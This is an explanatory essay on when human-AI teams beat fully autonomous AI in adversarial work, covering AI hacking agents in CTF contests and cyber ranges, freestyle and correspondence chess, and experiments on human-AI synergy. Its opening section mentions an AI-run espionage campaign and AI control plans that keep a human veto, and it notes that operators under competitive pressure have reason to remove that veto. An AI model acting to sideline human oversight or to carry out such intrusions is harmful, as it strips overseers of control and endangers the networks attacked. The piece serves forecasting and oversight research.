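# When human-AI teams outperform fully autonomous AI in adversarial technical work

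## What it means for a team to beat an autonomous system

People and AI systems now often work together on technical tasks where an opponent is trying to make them fail, such as playing chess or breaking into computer networks to test their security. In a *hybrid team*, people and AI work on the same task, and the people can steer, check or overrule the AI. Under *full autonomy*, the AI receives a task description and works to the end without further human input. Hybrid teams have sometimes done better than the AI alone at such tasks, but sometimes human involvement has made the results worse.

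Forecasters of AI-driven cyberattacks need to know whether a human-AI team is stronger than the AI alone. If a skilled person still adds a lot, a test of the AI alone understates what that person could do with it, and the supply of skilled people limits how many serious attacks can happen. That limit disappears if the person adds nothing. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an intermediate case, an espionage campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points. These figures don't show whether the interventions made the campaign succeed or its operators simply preferred to keep them.

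Whether a human teammate improves the result also matters for oversight, because many plans for controlling AI keep a person in a position to veto what it does. Nobody has much reason to remove that person if they improve the result, but every operator under competitive pressure has a reason to do so if they make it worse.

### Opponents, flags and simulated networks

Technical work is adversarial when much of its difficulty comes from someone trying to make it fail. A chess player faces an opponent who looks for the weakest point in each move, whereas an engineer sizing a beam faces a load that does not respond to the design. The opponent may also finish their work before the contest starts, as when a puzzle designer hides a weakness in a program. A live opponent may make human judgement more valuable, because they can set traps for a predictable machine, but they can also take advantage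 of delay.

The AI in recent contests is usually an *agent*, a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Tang, Janis and colleagues ran agents beside student teams at a campus contest, and their paper, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), describes the agent's cycle as plan, act and observe. The agent reasons about what to try, runs a command on an isolated computer and reads the output, then repeats the cycle until it submits a correct answer or runs out of turns or resources.

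Much of the evidence on hacking comes from *capture the flag* (CTF) contests, in which teams solve challenges to find a secret text, the flag, and submit it for points. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021) identifies the *Jeopardy-style* CTF as the most common format. Each challenge is a separate puzzle, such as an encrypted message, a program to take apart, or a website with a deliberate flaw. Teams work in parallel and cannot interfere with one another. In an *attack-defence contest*, teams attack and defend running systems, and they earn points at regular intervals for each system they control at that moment. The rules typically require the systems to stay available, so a team cannot protect a weak service by switching it off.

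A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network where people can safely test multi-step attacks. *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency NIST, describes a copy of an organisation's systems and applications connected to a simulated internet. One range in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), represents a corporate network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. Testers can therefore record how far an attacker got, whereas a single puzzle shows only whether the attacker solved it.

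### Augmentation and synergy

A human-AI team achieves *augmentation* when it does better than the people alone, and *synergy* when it does better than both the people alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, notes that augmentation can be the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Anyone free to choose between the people, the AI and the team would want synergy, because without it the stronger party alone would do at least as well as the team.

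Researchers often measure only whether teams beat people working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis* gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, but only 171 of those effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone. Across the whole collection, teams beat people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the 171 comparisons that allowed a check for synergy, teams fell about a third of a standard deviation short of the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

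*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven clinical data sets. In one, clinicians judged short colonoscopy videos for potential bleeding, first unaided and then after seeing the output of a simulated AI. They were right 73% of the time unaided and 78% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 83% of the time. Seeing the AI's output helped the clinicians, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone. A study that measured only the clinicians, with and without the AI, would have counted this as a success for teamwork.

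### Rescues and spoils

Simple arithmetic shows how a competent person can lower the score of a good machine. Suppose the AI alone succeeds with probability *a*. The person turns a share *r* of its failures into successes (the *rescue rate*) and a share *s* of its successes into failures (the *spoiling rate*). The team's chance of success is then

*a* + *r*(1 − *a*) − *sa*

and the team beats the AI only if *r*(1 − *a*) is greater than *sa*.

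In an invented example with *a* = 0.70, *r* = 0.20 and *s* = 0.10, the AI alone solves 70 of 100 tasks and fails 30. The person rescues 6 of the failures and spoils 7 of the successes, so the team succeeds with probability 0.69, slightly less than the AI alone. The team does worse even though the person's rescue rate is twice their spoil rate, because the AI has more successes to spoil than failures to rescue.

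Dividing through gives the condition another form: *r*/*s* must exceed *a*/(1 − *a*). That threshold climbs steeply as the AI improves.

| AI's success rate alone (*a*) | Ratio *r*/*s* the person must exceed | Rescue rate needed if *s* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | above 0.10 |
| 0.70 | about 2.3 | above 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 9 | above 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 19 | impossible |

The last row implies that when an AI succeeds 95% of the time, a person who spoils more than about one in nineteen of its successes lowers the score even if they rescue every failure.

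The clinical data fit this arithmetic. In the bleeding study, the counts that Campagner and colleagues publish imply that the clinicians rescued 414 of the AI's 852 errors (49%) and spoiled 702 of its 4,297 correct answers (16%). Their rescue rate was about three times their spoil rate, but it needed to be five times as high for the team to match the AI. In another of the seven data sets, 21 endoscopists diagnosed video clips of colorectal lesions with a real AI tool. They rescued a smaller share of its errors, 42%, but spoiled only 5.5% of its correct answers, and the tool was less accurate than the AI in the bleeding study, at 73%. The team reached 80%, higher than both the tool and the 77% the doctors reached on their own.

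Campagner and colleagues prove an equivalent condition in their own notation, along with the corresponding condition for the AI's effect on the person's answers. Synergy requires both. They also describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong advantage for the AI coincides with people failing to catch its errors. They suspect that strong AI makes people less vigilant. That may explain part of the trap, but another part would remain even if a person's vigilance never changed, because the threshold rises with *a*.

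A person who is less accurate than an AI can still improve on the AI's results. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) used data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 71%, but people talking with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. With its help, they moved from a wrong answer to a right one on an estimated 29% of tasks and from right to wrong on 8.6%. These figures resemble *r* and *s*, but they can't be used in the formula above because they measure how the AI changed the person's answers.

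Being able to converse with the AI seems to matter. Riedl and Weidmann found that people scored higher with the AI than alone, even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. In a second data set, where people received fixed advice and could not reply, the pair did worse than people alone on every item the AI got wrong. Redirecting an agent halfway through a task is closer to conversation than to receiving fixed advice, though multiple-choice questions are quite different from hacking.

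### When a program checks the answer

The doctors could spoil a correct answer because they had no confirmation that it was correct. In a Jeopardy-style CTF, a flag has a fixed format and a program checks it, so a teammate's doubts cannot undo a correct submission. *s* is therefore close to zero, and the main harm a person does is to slow the team down. A person can still spoil an answer when the clock is short, for instance by steering the agent off a promising line until the contest ends. In an attack-defence contest, the full risk of spoiling returns, because a clumsy repair can take down the team's own service.

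Automatic checking helps the machine as well. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Repeated attempts raised scores by about 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by about 9 when they did not. A teammate who mainly tells the agent that its answer is wrong and to try again duplicates feedback that a flag checker already provides.

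### The fair rival

A team usually gets more time than the AI had when it was scored alone. The agent keeps working while a person reads the logs and thinks of a new approach, so when the team solves a challenge the AI had failed, the success may be partly due to the extra attempts. A fair comparison gives the AI the same extra time, attempts and computing power. If *q* is the share of the AI's failures that this extra budget would rescue without human help, then when *s* is near zero, the person adds something only if *r* is greater than *q*. In the invented example, a person who spoils nothing and rescues 20% of failures raises the score from 0.70 to 0.76, but if another autonomous attempt would rescue 25%, the AI alone reaches 0.775.

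On hacking tasks *q* can be large. An evaluator can spend extra computing power on one longer run or on several separate attempts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that this extra computing power appears to help most where an agent can check its own work, as in code, mathematics and cyber tasks. AISI measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 80%, where length is the time a human expert would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) increased the time horizon of frontier models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI's study of cyber ranges found gains of up to 59% from a tenfold increase in tokens, which required no particular technical skill from the operator. An unskilled person who spends more on tokens can therefore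 produce an improvement that looks like expertise. McFadyen and colleagues argue for comparing generations of models at matched budgets, and the same reasoning applies to teams.

*Beyond Success Rate*, a 2026 comparison of security agents, found that larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of offensive CTF challenges, but did not meaningfully improve results on BOTS v1, a defensive exercise in searching security logs. On BOTS v1, the agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the key field or step. A person who notices the missed clue could plausibly help more than any number of repeated attempts.

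*AgentCyberRange* (2026) has results for an agent given either a hint or more attempts. GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's Codex agent, solved 19% of a set of web challenges in a single attempt, and 28% when it had three attempts and needed only one to succeed. With a first-level hint, which told the agent where on the site to look, it solved 36% in a single attempt and took slightly less time than without the hint. The hint therefore raised the solve rate more than two extra attempts did. However, the hint was reliable because it came with the benchmark, and a teammate who has to work out where to look will sometimes point to the wrong page.

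### How much the person does

The degree of human involvement varies. At the most involved, a person writes every prompt, runs the commands and gives the results to the model. With less involvement, the agent works by itself apart from an occasional hint from a person. In a fully autonomous system, nobody intervenes.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) divides this range into five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. An approver is involved only when the agent fails, reaches a risky state or needs consent. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off switch. For security work, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) puts the critical boundary between a person who approves each action ("in the loop") and one who sets limits in advance,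 supervises and can stop the system ("on the loop"). People "out of the loop" learn about actions afterwards or not at all.

Xi, Shao and colleagues, who organise CTFs for users of language models, sort entries into human-in-the-loop, hybrid and autonomous in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026). Their "hybrid" category is narrower than the hybrid team defined above, covering agents that run on their own for stretches while people intervene selectively to unblock them. In the autonomous category, people may start, stop or monitor a run but may not change prompts or enter commands during it, though they have still built or adapted the agent beforehand.

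The person's position affects *r* and *s* as well as the time spent. Someone who directs every step has many chances to correct or mislead the agent, which has to wait each time. Someone who steps in only when the agent is stuck mostly affects runs that were already likely to fail, so they have few successes to spoil. An approver who has stopped reading the requests adds delay without rescuing or spoiling any runs.

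Final scores seldom show whether a human-AI team or an autonomous system earned them, because a correct flag looks the same whoever found it. Xi and colleagues therefore require conversation logs or the agent's record of its actions, and they give no score for a flag that appears without the steps leading to it.

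## Chess players with engines against engines alone

Chess has the longest record of human-machine teams competing against machines. Players use *chess engines*, programs that evaluate positions and choose moves. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, over six games. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, under rules that let both players consult a computer. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, but the León match ended 3–3.

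Both players at León had an engine, so the match could not show whether a hybrid team was stronger than an engine by itself. *Freestyle chess* allowed that comparison, because players could consult any engine or person, or let an engine play alone. (The name now often refers to an unrelated form of chess with a randomised starting position.) Between 2005 and 2008 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight freestyle tournaments on the Playchess server, organised with the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele*, which is why they are known as the PAL/CSS events. Chess players call the hybrid teams that entered them "centaurs".

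### The first tournament and the amateurs who won it

In the 2005 tournament, each player had an hour per game plus 15 seconds per move. Hydra, a chess machine built on special hardware, drew much of the interest. It entered in 16-processor and 32-processor versions, but neither reached the quarter-finals. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers, and only one, a four-processor server called Dieb Fritz, played without human help. It lost to the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a weaker computer.

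One of Kosyrev's wins shows what a person could add at the time. By move 17, two of the engine's pawns were stuck on dark squares, blocking its own dark-squared bishop. Kosyrev traded off most of the other pieces over the next twenty or so moves, and the engine lost because of its weak bishop. ChessBase's commentator thought engines could not work with plans that long, and ChessBase concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the most powerful chess-playing entity on the planet.

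A few days later two amateurs from New Hampshire won the tournament. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who played as ZackS, had US ratings of 1685 and just under 1400, which are typical for club players. Grandmasters are usually rated 2500 or more, and a gap of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%. The pair used three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that in the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2.5 to 1.5, although he had his own computers and a colleague rated above 2600.

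Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, based on their experience of similar positions or because the engines agreed on them. Each then explored different lines. When one found something promising, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had studied how each engine judged particular kinds of position. They also tried to overcome the *horizon effect*, an engine's tendency to misjudge a position when the decisive event lies just beyond the depth of its search.

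They prepared heavily as well. In their last win against Dobrov, they chose an opening Stephen had tested in hundreds of games on the server, and on move 16 they played an idea he had found in a correspondence game. By then they had more time on the clock than they had started with, while Dobrov had used several minutes. They used the extra time to probe the position. On move 23 they rejected the move nearly all their engines ranked first, because another move would force Dobrov to misplace his queen if he wanted to advance his central pawns.

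### Kasparov's claim about process

*Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* reports that Kasparov drew a general lesson from this result. He held that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more surprisingly, to a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

ZackS scored 6 out of 7 in the qualifier and 6.5 out of 8 in the main tournament, finishing a full point clear both times, so the pair's success was not just a lucky final. Their later results were more mixed. In the 2007 qualifier for the sixth tournament, ZackS came 54th of 112 with 4 points from 8 games. The following year, ChessBase reported, Cramton reached the final of the eighth tournament under another name, so some of the skill was lasting.

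Better evidence comes from a 2022 analysis by Sebastian Krakowski, Johannes Luger and Sebastian Raisch, who compared the same people's results in ordinary tournaments and in freestyle. They found no correspondence between the two, according to the summary in *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025). Krakowski and colleagues argued that freestyle success depends on different skills, possibly technical ones such as configuring the machine.

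That partly supports Kasparov, since a high rating evidently did not make someone good at working with engines. But Cramton and Stephen's "process" included a lot of chess knowledge, such as an opening repertoire they had tested for this purpose and firm opinions about which positions engines misplay. Their ratings measured how well they played unaided against a clock, which is a poor guide to how much they knew about these openings. No one tested the same procedure with several players, or several procedures with the same player, so the tournaments don't show how much of the pair's success came from the process and how much from the preparation and knowledge that came with it.

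### Engines that entered alone

Unaided engines did much better in the second tournament, in 2006. The organisers cut the time to 45 minutes per player plus 5 seconds per move. Vigi Varkey, an unknown programmer, won the main stage with 7.5 out of 8 by letting the engine Rybka play without intervention on a single Pentium processor. Nickel (2006), in *Freestyle tournament*, counted 146 entrants, of whom nearly 100 played as hybrid teams and only 24 let the engine play alone throughout, but four of the eight finalists were pure engines. Only two of about thirty titled players reached the final.

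Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who played in these events and reported on them, suspected that the shorter time limit was the cause. An engine with a good opening database is hard to outplay from the start, so even a grandmaster needs time to find a plan that is promising but not too risky. Hybrid teams also got tired, because four rounds in a row meant about eight hours of continuous analysis. Twenty-five entrants switched between playing as a team and letting the engine play alone, often to escape the strain.

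Hydra won the 2006 final under the name Zor-Champ, but it is unclear whether this was a win for an engine alone. ChessBase's count of four pure engines in the final is correct only if Hydra was one of them. But a year later Nickel was still waiting for the first engine-only champion, and Shoresh and Loewenstein write that hybrid teams won all eight tournaments. Hydra's larger machine had also received some human help in 2005.

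By the sixth tournament, in 2007, with the time back at an hour plus 15 seconds a move, about half of the entrants let their engines play automatically, and these entrants took five of the ten places in the final. Mission Control, a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors, won the qualifier. In *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, Nickel (2007) recalled that when he faced it in the fifth round, he could not tell whether his opponent was a team or an engine. He expected the final to be harder for it because everyone would now prepare. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that Mission Control came sixth and that the International Masters Vasik and Iweta Rajlich won. Vasik Rajlich had written Rybka, so the winning team knew the engine well.

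Nickel later remarked that hybrid teams repeatedly did better in round-robin finals, where they knew their opponents beforehand, than in open events, where pairings were announced shortly before each round. So much of the human contribution came before the game. Humans also contributed by treating the engine as an opponent with known weaknesses, which is possible only if the engine does not change between preparation and play.

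A single result from these events is weak evidence of which kind of entrant was stronger, though, because the tournaments had eight rounds, many draws and the occasional lost connection or engine bug. Anson Williams, for example, finished 83rd in the qualifier for the sixth tournament and won the seventh.

### Regan's comparison of move quality

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, avoided some of that noise by judging the moves instead of the results. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to analyse games from all eight PAL/CSS tournaments, the León events, computer championships and correspondence finals, searching each position to a nominal depth of 19 half-moves. He grouped the moves into 4,374 data points, each a performance of at least 100 moves, with 850 from the PAL/CSS tournaments.

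He used three measures of quality:

- *Move-matching* is the percentage of moves that coincide with Stockfish's first choice.
- *Raw error* is the average loss per move, in units of a pawn, as Stockfish judges it. A move that matches the first choice loses nothing.
- *Scaled error* is the same average after shrinking errors made in lopsided positions. People make markedly larger errors when they are already ahead or behind, and engines do so almost as much.

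For the two error measures, Regan discarded positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

A player can find the preferred move more often than another player and still have a higher average error, because move-matching counts a harmless alternative and a blunder equally as misses. In an invented example, one player matches 60 moves out of 100 and loses 0.05 of a pawn on each of the others, for an average error of 0.02. Another matches only 55 but loses 0.02 of a pawn on each of the remaining 45, for an average error of 0.009.

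Regan compared the 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines alone from 2005 to 2008. If the groups performed equally, each would supply about half of the top 100 performances. On move-matching, freestyle supplied 85 of the top 100 and 8 of the top 10. On raw and scaled error, it supplied slightly less than half.

One set of engine games explains that split. Half of the engine performances came from CEGT, a group that runs long matches between engines to rate them, and these did best on both error measures, ahead of other computer-only events from the same years. Neither involved humans, so the absence of people cannot explain the lower error in the CEGT games. Longer thinking time may explain it. The CEGT matches that Regan highlighted gave each side two hours for the first 40 moves, an hour for the next 20 and half an hour for the rest, while the freestyle tournaments gave as little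 as 45 minutes for the game plus a few seconds a move. Hardware also differed, and Regan's comparison does not correct for hardware or thinking time.

A third confound favours the freestyle teams. Most consulted several engines, and a move that two or three engines recommend is more likely to match a later engine's top choice. The high match rate may therefore be due to combining engines, which a simple program could do, as much as to human judgement.

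Some of the 850 performances in the freestyle group must have come from engines playing alone, because Regan included all the freestyle tournaments, and in the sixth about half of the entrants let their engines play by themselves. This makes the comparison less reliable and probably makes the teams look more like engines than they were.

Regan had already run a version of the study in 2010 with Rybka 3 as the judge, but many teams had used earlier versions of Rybka and might have scored well simply by agreeing with it. This bias should be smaller with Stockfish 4 as the judge, because only its predecessor, Glaurung, existed in those years. The judge rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players did. Regan compares it to a net that can measure the density of particles in water even though most of them slip through the holes. That is reasonable for averages over thousands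 of moves, but when a person contributes a rare deep idea that a shallow search misses, the judge would mark the move as an error.

### A small lead in 2014

The Freestyle Battle 2014, held six years after the last PAL/CSS tournament, tested hybrid teams directly against much stronger engines. The 30 invited players met in a round robin, each with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Before every round, they could choose to play as a hybrid team or let an engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds, hybrid teams had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13 of their 96 games against engines, a lead of 53.5 to 42.5.

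Part of the teams' lead came from playing White, which moves first, more often than Black. They had White in 54 of the 96 games and scored 20 of their 24 wins with it. Weighting White and Black games equally lowers their share of the points from 55.7% to about 54.4%. If the two sides were equally strong, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight. Nickel concluded that the teams' advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening and almost vanished when they gained nothing there.

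The teams' results also depended on the machine they faced. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine, Cryptic, on computers with 16 to 20 processor cores, while the most common processor in the tournament had four or six. Cryptic played 30 of the 96 games and broke even, with 4 wins, 22 draws and 4 losses. The teams scored about 58% against all the other engines. Thirty games is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if better hardware could replace the person.

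According to Nickel, a person could still help an engine by deciding how long to spend on a move, ordering a deeper search of a critical line, comparing programs, choosing between moves that an engine rated as equal, and applying knowledge of pawn structures. But handling the analysis took time, and people made mistakes operating the software. An engine on its own kept calculating during its opponent's turn and could reply at once if it had predicted the move.

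In one game between two hybrid teams, Erdogan Günes had a winning attack but exchanged queens instead, because several engines rated the winning move as no better than a draw. The attack required a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared only about ten moves later. On a standard four-core computer, Stockfish took three minutes to find the first move of the attack. Houdini took 80 minutes to rank it first, and only by a small margin. Günes spent three and a half minutes on the decision. In that time his opponent noticed the danger on the screen, because another engine, Komodo, was analysing the correct line.

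Either a person with strong attacking instincts or an entrant who happened to run a different engine could have rescued Günes's game. All the freestyle evidence makes it hard to separate human skill from the choice of engine, because the human's work included comparing engines, the task that least needed a human.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days for each move, so they avoid most of the time problems that Nickel described. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and its world championship typically gives players 50 days for ten moves. If people can still improve on engines anywhere, correspondence chess is the most likely place.

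In *Better than an engine* (Fischer, 2016), Leonardo Ljubičić of Croatia, then the world correspondence chess champion, said that players still mattered in choosing a suitable opening and in steering the engine towards or away from certain kinds of position. His rating in ordinary chess was about 2200 and he put the engines at around 3300, so he saw little sense in someone of his strength picking between the moves of several engines. He preferred to use one or two for years, until he knew which positions they played badly. He also advised watching the search rather than leaving a computer running for hours and playing whatever move came out at the end.

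A game from the final that made Ljubičić champion shows his method. He picked an opening in which his opponent had a habit he thought he could exploit, and aimed for a position he liked on general grounds without working out its consequences. On move 30, the engines' top choice was a rook move. But as he watched them search deeper, White's evaluation did not improve, which he took as a sign that a different approach was needed. He instead gave up a pawn to bring his king into play. After that he could not find a clear win himself, and the engines' calculation gradually wore down the defence.

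Ljubičić's account is some evidence that more computing power alone would not have done the same job, because he noticed that further search along the engine's preferred line was not helping. Still, an engine that misjudges a position after an hour may judge it correctly after a week or on a faster machine, and engines improved so fast that better software could soon do what had taken him patient analysis. He noted himself that the engines of the day had missed one of White's attacking manoeuvres in that game because it lay too deep in their search.

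The championship results show how quickly winning games became difficult. Hans Berliner won the fifth final, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses. ICCF's tables for *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* show the winners' margins narrowing, and The Washington Times (2016) gives Ljubičić's score as four wins and twelve draws. The figures for the most recent championships come from Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd, and from the federation's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026).

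| World championship final | Winner | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | Hans Berliner | 12 |
| 24th | Marjan Šemrl | 6 |
| 28th | Leonardo Ljubičić | 4 |
| 29th | Aleksandr Dronov | 3 |
| 32nd | Jon Edwards | 2 |
| 34th (unfinished) | None yet | 0 in every game so far |

The 34th final began in December 2024. When Tani reported to the ICCF's 2026 congress, 54% of its games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!" Even so, entries for the championship's preliminary stage rose by almost 23% from 2025 to 2026.

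Accident played a part in even the few wins in the 32nd final. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards says that one of his wins came from a clerical error. A reader in the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* checked several of the last-placed player's losses and found that the final positions were level. No one else in the tournament won or lost more than two games.

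Edwards attributes the change to a new generation of engines that evaluate positions with neural networks. Before then, he could still beat opponents by out-researching them. In one game he rejected the continuation that a standard opening book recommended and the engines of the time favoured, because that line won a pawn but led to an ending that the defender could block completely. He found an alternative that kept the rooks on the board and won, and he says the engines could not calculate far enough ahead to evaluate it. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new move on the twelfth turn that at first appears to lose a piece.

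By the world final that began in 2020, this had become much harder. Against Sergey Osipov, Edwards chose an opening with a fixed pawn structure so that he could manoeuvre for a very long time without committing himself. He had a four-step plan to lure one of Black's pawns forward until Black's position collapsed. Part of the plan took 37 moves to complete. He believed the rest would also work, but it would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and a player may claim a draw after 50 such moves. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw. He describes long manoeuvres of this kind as the main hope humans have left.

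Edwards has also had to revise his view of his older games, after running them through neural-network engines and finding serious errors in almost all of them. It is quite possible that some human ideas won games in the 2000s and 2010s because the opponent's engine could not refute them, and that they would fail today.

### A weaker partner in simulation

Tournament records cannot separate a person's judgement from their hardware and choice of engines, so Shoresh and Loewenstein built a simulated team in which they could control all three. The "human" was Maia, a network trained only on games between people, in a version that plays like a strong amateur rated about 1900. Its partner was Leela, a network that learned chess only by playing against itself. The opponent was Stockfish.

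In each position, Maia and Leela each proposed a move. If they agreed, the team played that move. If they disagreed, a third program, the *manager*, chose one of the two. Neither network was allowed to search ahead. Shoresh and Loewenstein tested for synergy by comparing scores against the same opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Each test covered 1,000 games from 500 starting positions, with the team playing both colours.

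In the first experiment the two partners were about equally strong. Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela 0.35. The managers produced very different results:

| Who chose between the two moves | Team's score |
|---|---|
| A coin toss | Between the two partners' own scores |
| Stockfish, looking one step ahead | 0.48 |
| Stockfish, at its best search depth | 0.50 |
| A network trained on game results | 0.54 |
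| An "oracle" that simulated the rest of the game | 0.80 |

Making the Stockfish manager much stronger barely improved the team's score. At a search depth of 15, Stockfish would have scored 0.94 playing the opponent alone, but the team never scored much above 0.50 when Stockfish chose between Maia's and Leela's moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to a "curse of knowledge", in which the strong manager evaluates each move as though it would play the rest of the game itself, so it chooses moves that lead to positions it could handle but Maia and Leela cannot.

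The trained manager did better with far less chess knowledge. It was given the position but neither of the proposed moves, so it could not judge the moves themselves. Instead, it learned which partner tended to do better in which positions. To train it, Shoresh and Loewenstein took positions where the partners had disagreed, played out the game from each move, and recorded which one led to the better result. The network did learn some chess, such as paying more attention to pieces under attack, but the researchers could find no simple rule in what it had learned. A basic statistical model using features such as the number of pieces or the safety of the king chose the same partner every time.

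This is a small-scale version of what Cramton, Stephen and Ljubičić said about themselves. They needed to know where the engine was unreliable, but they did not have to be better than it.

In the later experiments, the machine was the stronger partner, as it is in present-day chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia unchanged and paired it with three increasingly strong versions of Leela, raising the opponent's level to match. The trained manager and the Stockfish manager both still outperformed Leela alone at the smallest gap in strength, but neither did at the two larger gaps. The oracle still made large gains at every level, even though it rarely followed the weaker partner.

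The oracle behind those gains worked by simulating the actual opponent's replies, which no player can do during a game. Some of its advantage therefore came from knowing what the opponent would do, not from anything human-like in Maia's moves. Its results show that a much weaker partner sometimes proposes the better move against that opponent, but they give a real team no way to tell when. As the gap in strength grows, a smaller share of the weaker partner's suggestions help, and a manager that defers to the person slightly too often harms more games than it helps.

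The experiment also leaves out much of what freestyle players did. Maia and Leela could not discuss a position, a manager could not ask for a longer search, and no team could prepare an opening for a particular opponent, so real people might do better than the model. On the other hand, the trained manager learned from many replayed disagreements with a fixed partner and opponent. A correspondence player gets a few dozen games a year, and by the time they have learned an engine's weaknesses, a new version may have removed them.

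### When the team period in chess ended

The *team period* for a task is the span in which human-AI teams beat both people alone and the AI alone. In chess, 2005 is the earliest year with good evidence of one, since teams that year eliminated both Hydra machines and beat the only engine to reach the quarter-finals alone. The period may well have begun earlier. Kasparov and Topalov, each playing with an engine in 1998, could have been stronger than any engine of that year, but neither pairing played against an engine alone.

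The period when human-engine teams outperformed engines alone ended later in games that gave players more time to think. With 45 minutes a game, an engine playing alone could already dominate a large field in 2006. With 90 minutes, in 2014, the teams' lead was small enough to be due to chance, and it disappeared against the engine with the best hardware. In correspondence chess, Edwards could still cite a win through human preparation in 2017, but such wins had become very rare by the final that started in 2020. On this evidence, the period lasted about a decade in games of an hour or two, and somewhat longer in games with days per move.

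*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) relays a prediction by the writer Gwern Branwen that no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years, because people would soon be only a liability. The record roughly matches his time limit, but it does not show that people have become a liability. If they had, they would lose games, and the players in the 34th final are not losing any.

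The draws make it hard to date when people stopped improving on engines' results. Once engines hardly ever lose, a good player and someone who merely copied the engine's moves would both draw every game, so whatever the good player still knows cannot affect the score. The championship tables also cannot settle the argument about computing power, because every entrant combines a person with engines and nobody records how much hardware each used. A direct test would match a champion against a novice who enters an engine's moves, with the same computers and the same number of days for both.

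Correspondence players have begun to change the game so that it produces winners again. ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) discusses a scoring system that divides the points unequally in some drawn games. Another trial starts each game from a preset, unbalanced opening, as organisers of engine tournaments already do to get decisive results. One participant in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) was glad to be in a tournament where 99% of the games would not be draws. If experienced players consistently beat newcomers with equal hardware in such events, people were still contributing something that the draws had hidden.

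## Experiments on people working with and supervising machines

Chess tournaments rarely show how much the person contributed to a team's success, because nobody replayed the same games with the engine alone. Laboratory experiments can measure the person's contribution by giving the same task to people alone, to the AI alone, and to people with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three scores, and found 106 in 74 papers. Many tested several kinds of team, which gave a total of 370 comparisons.

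Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. A positive value in the table means the team did better.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
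| Team against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks that involve deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks that involve creating | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

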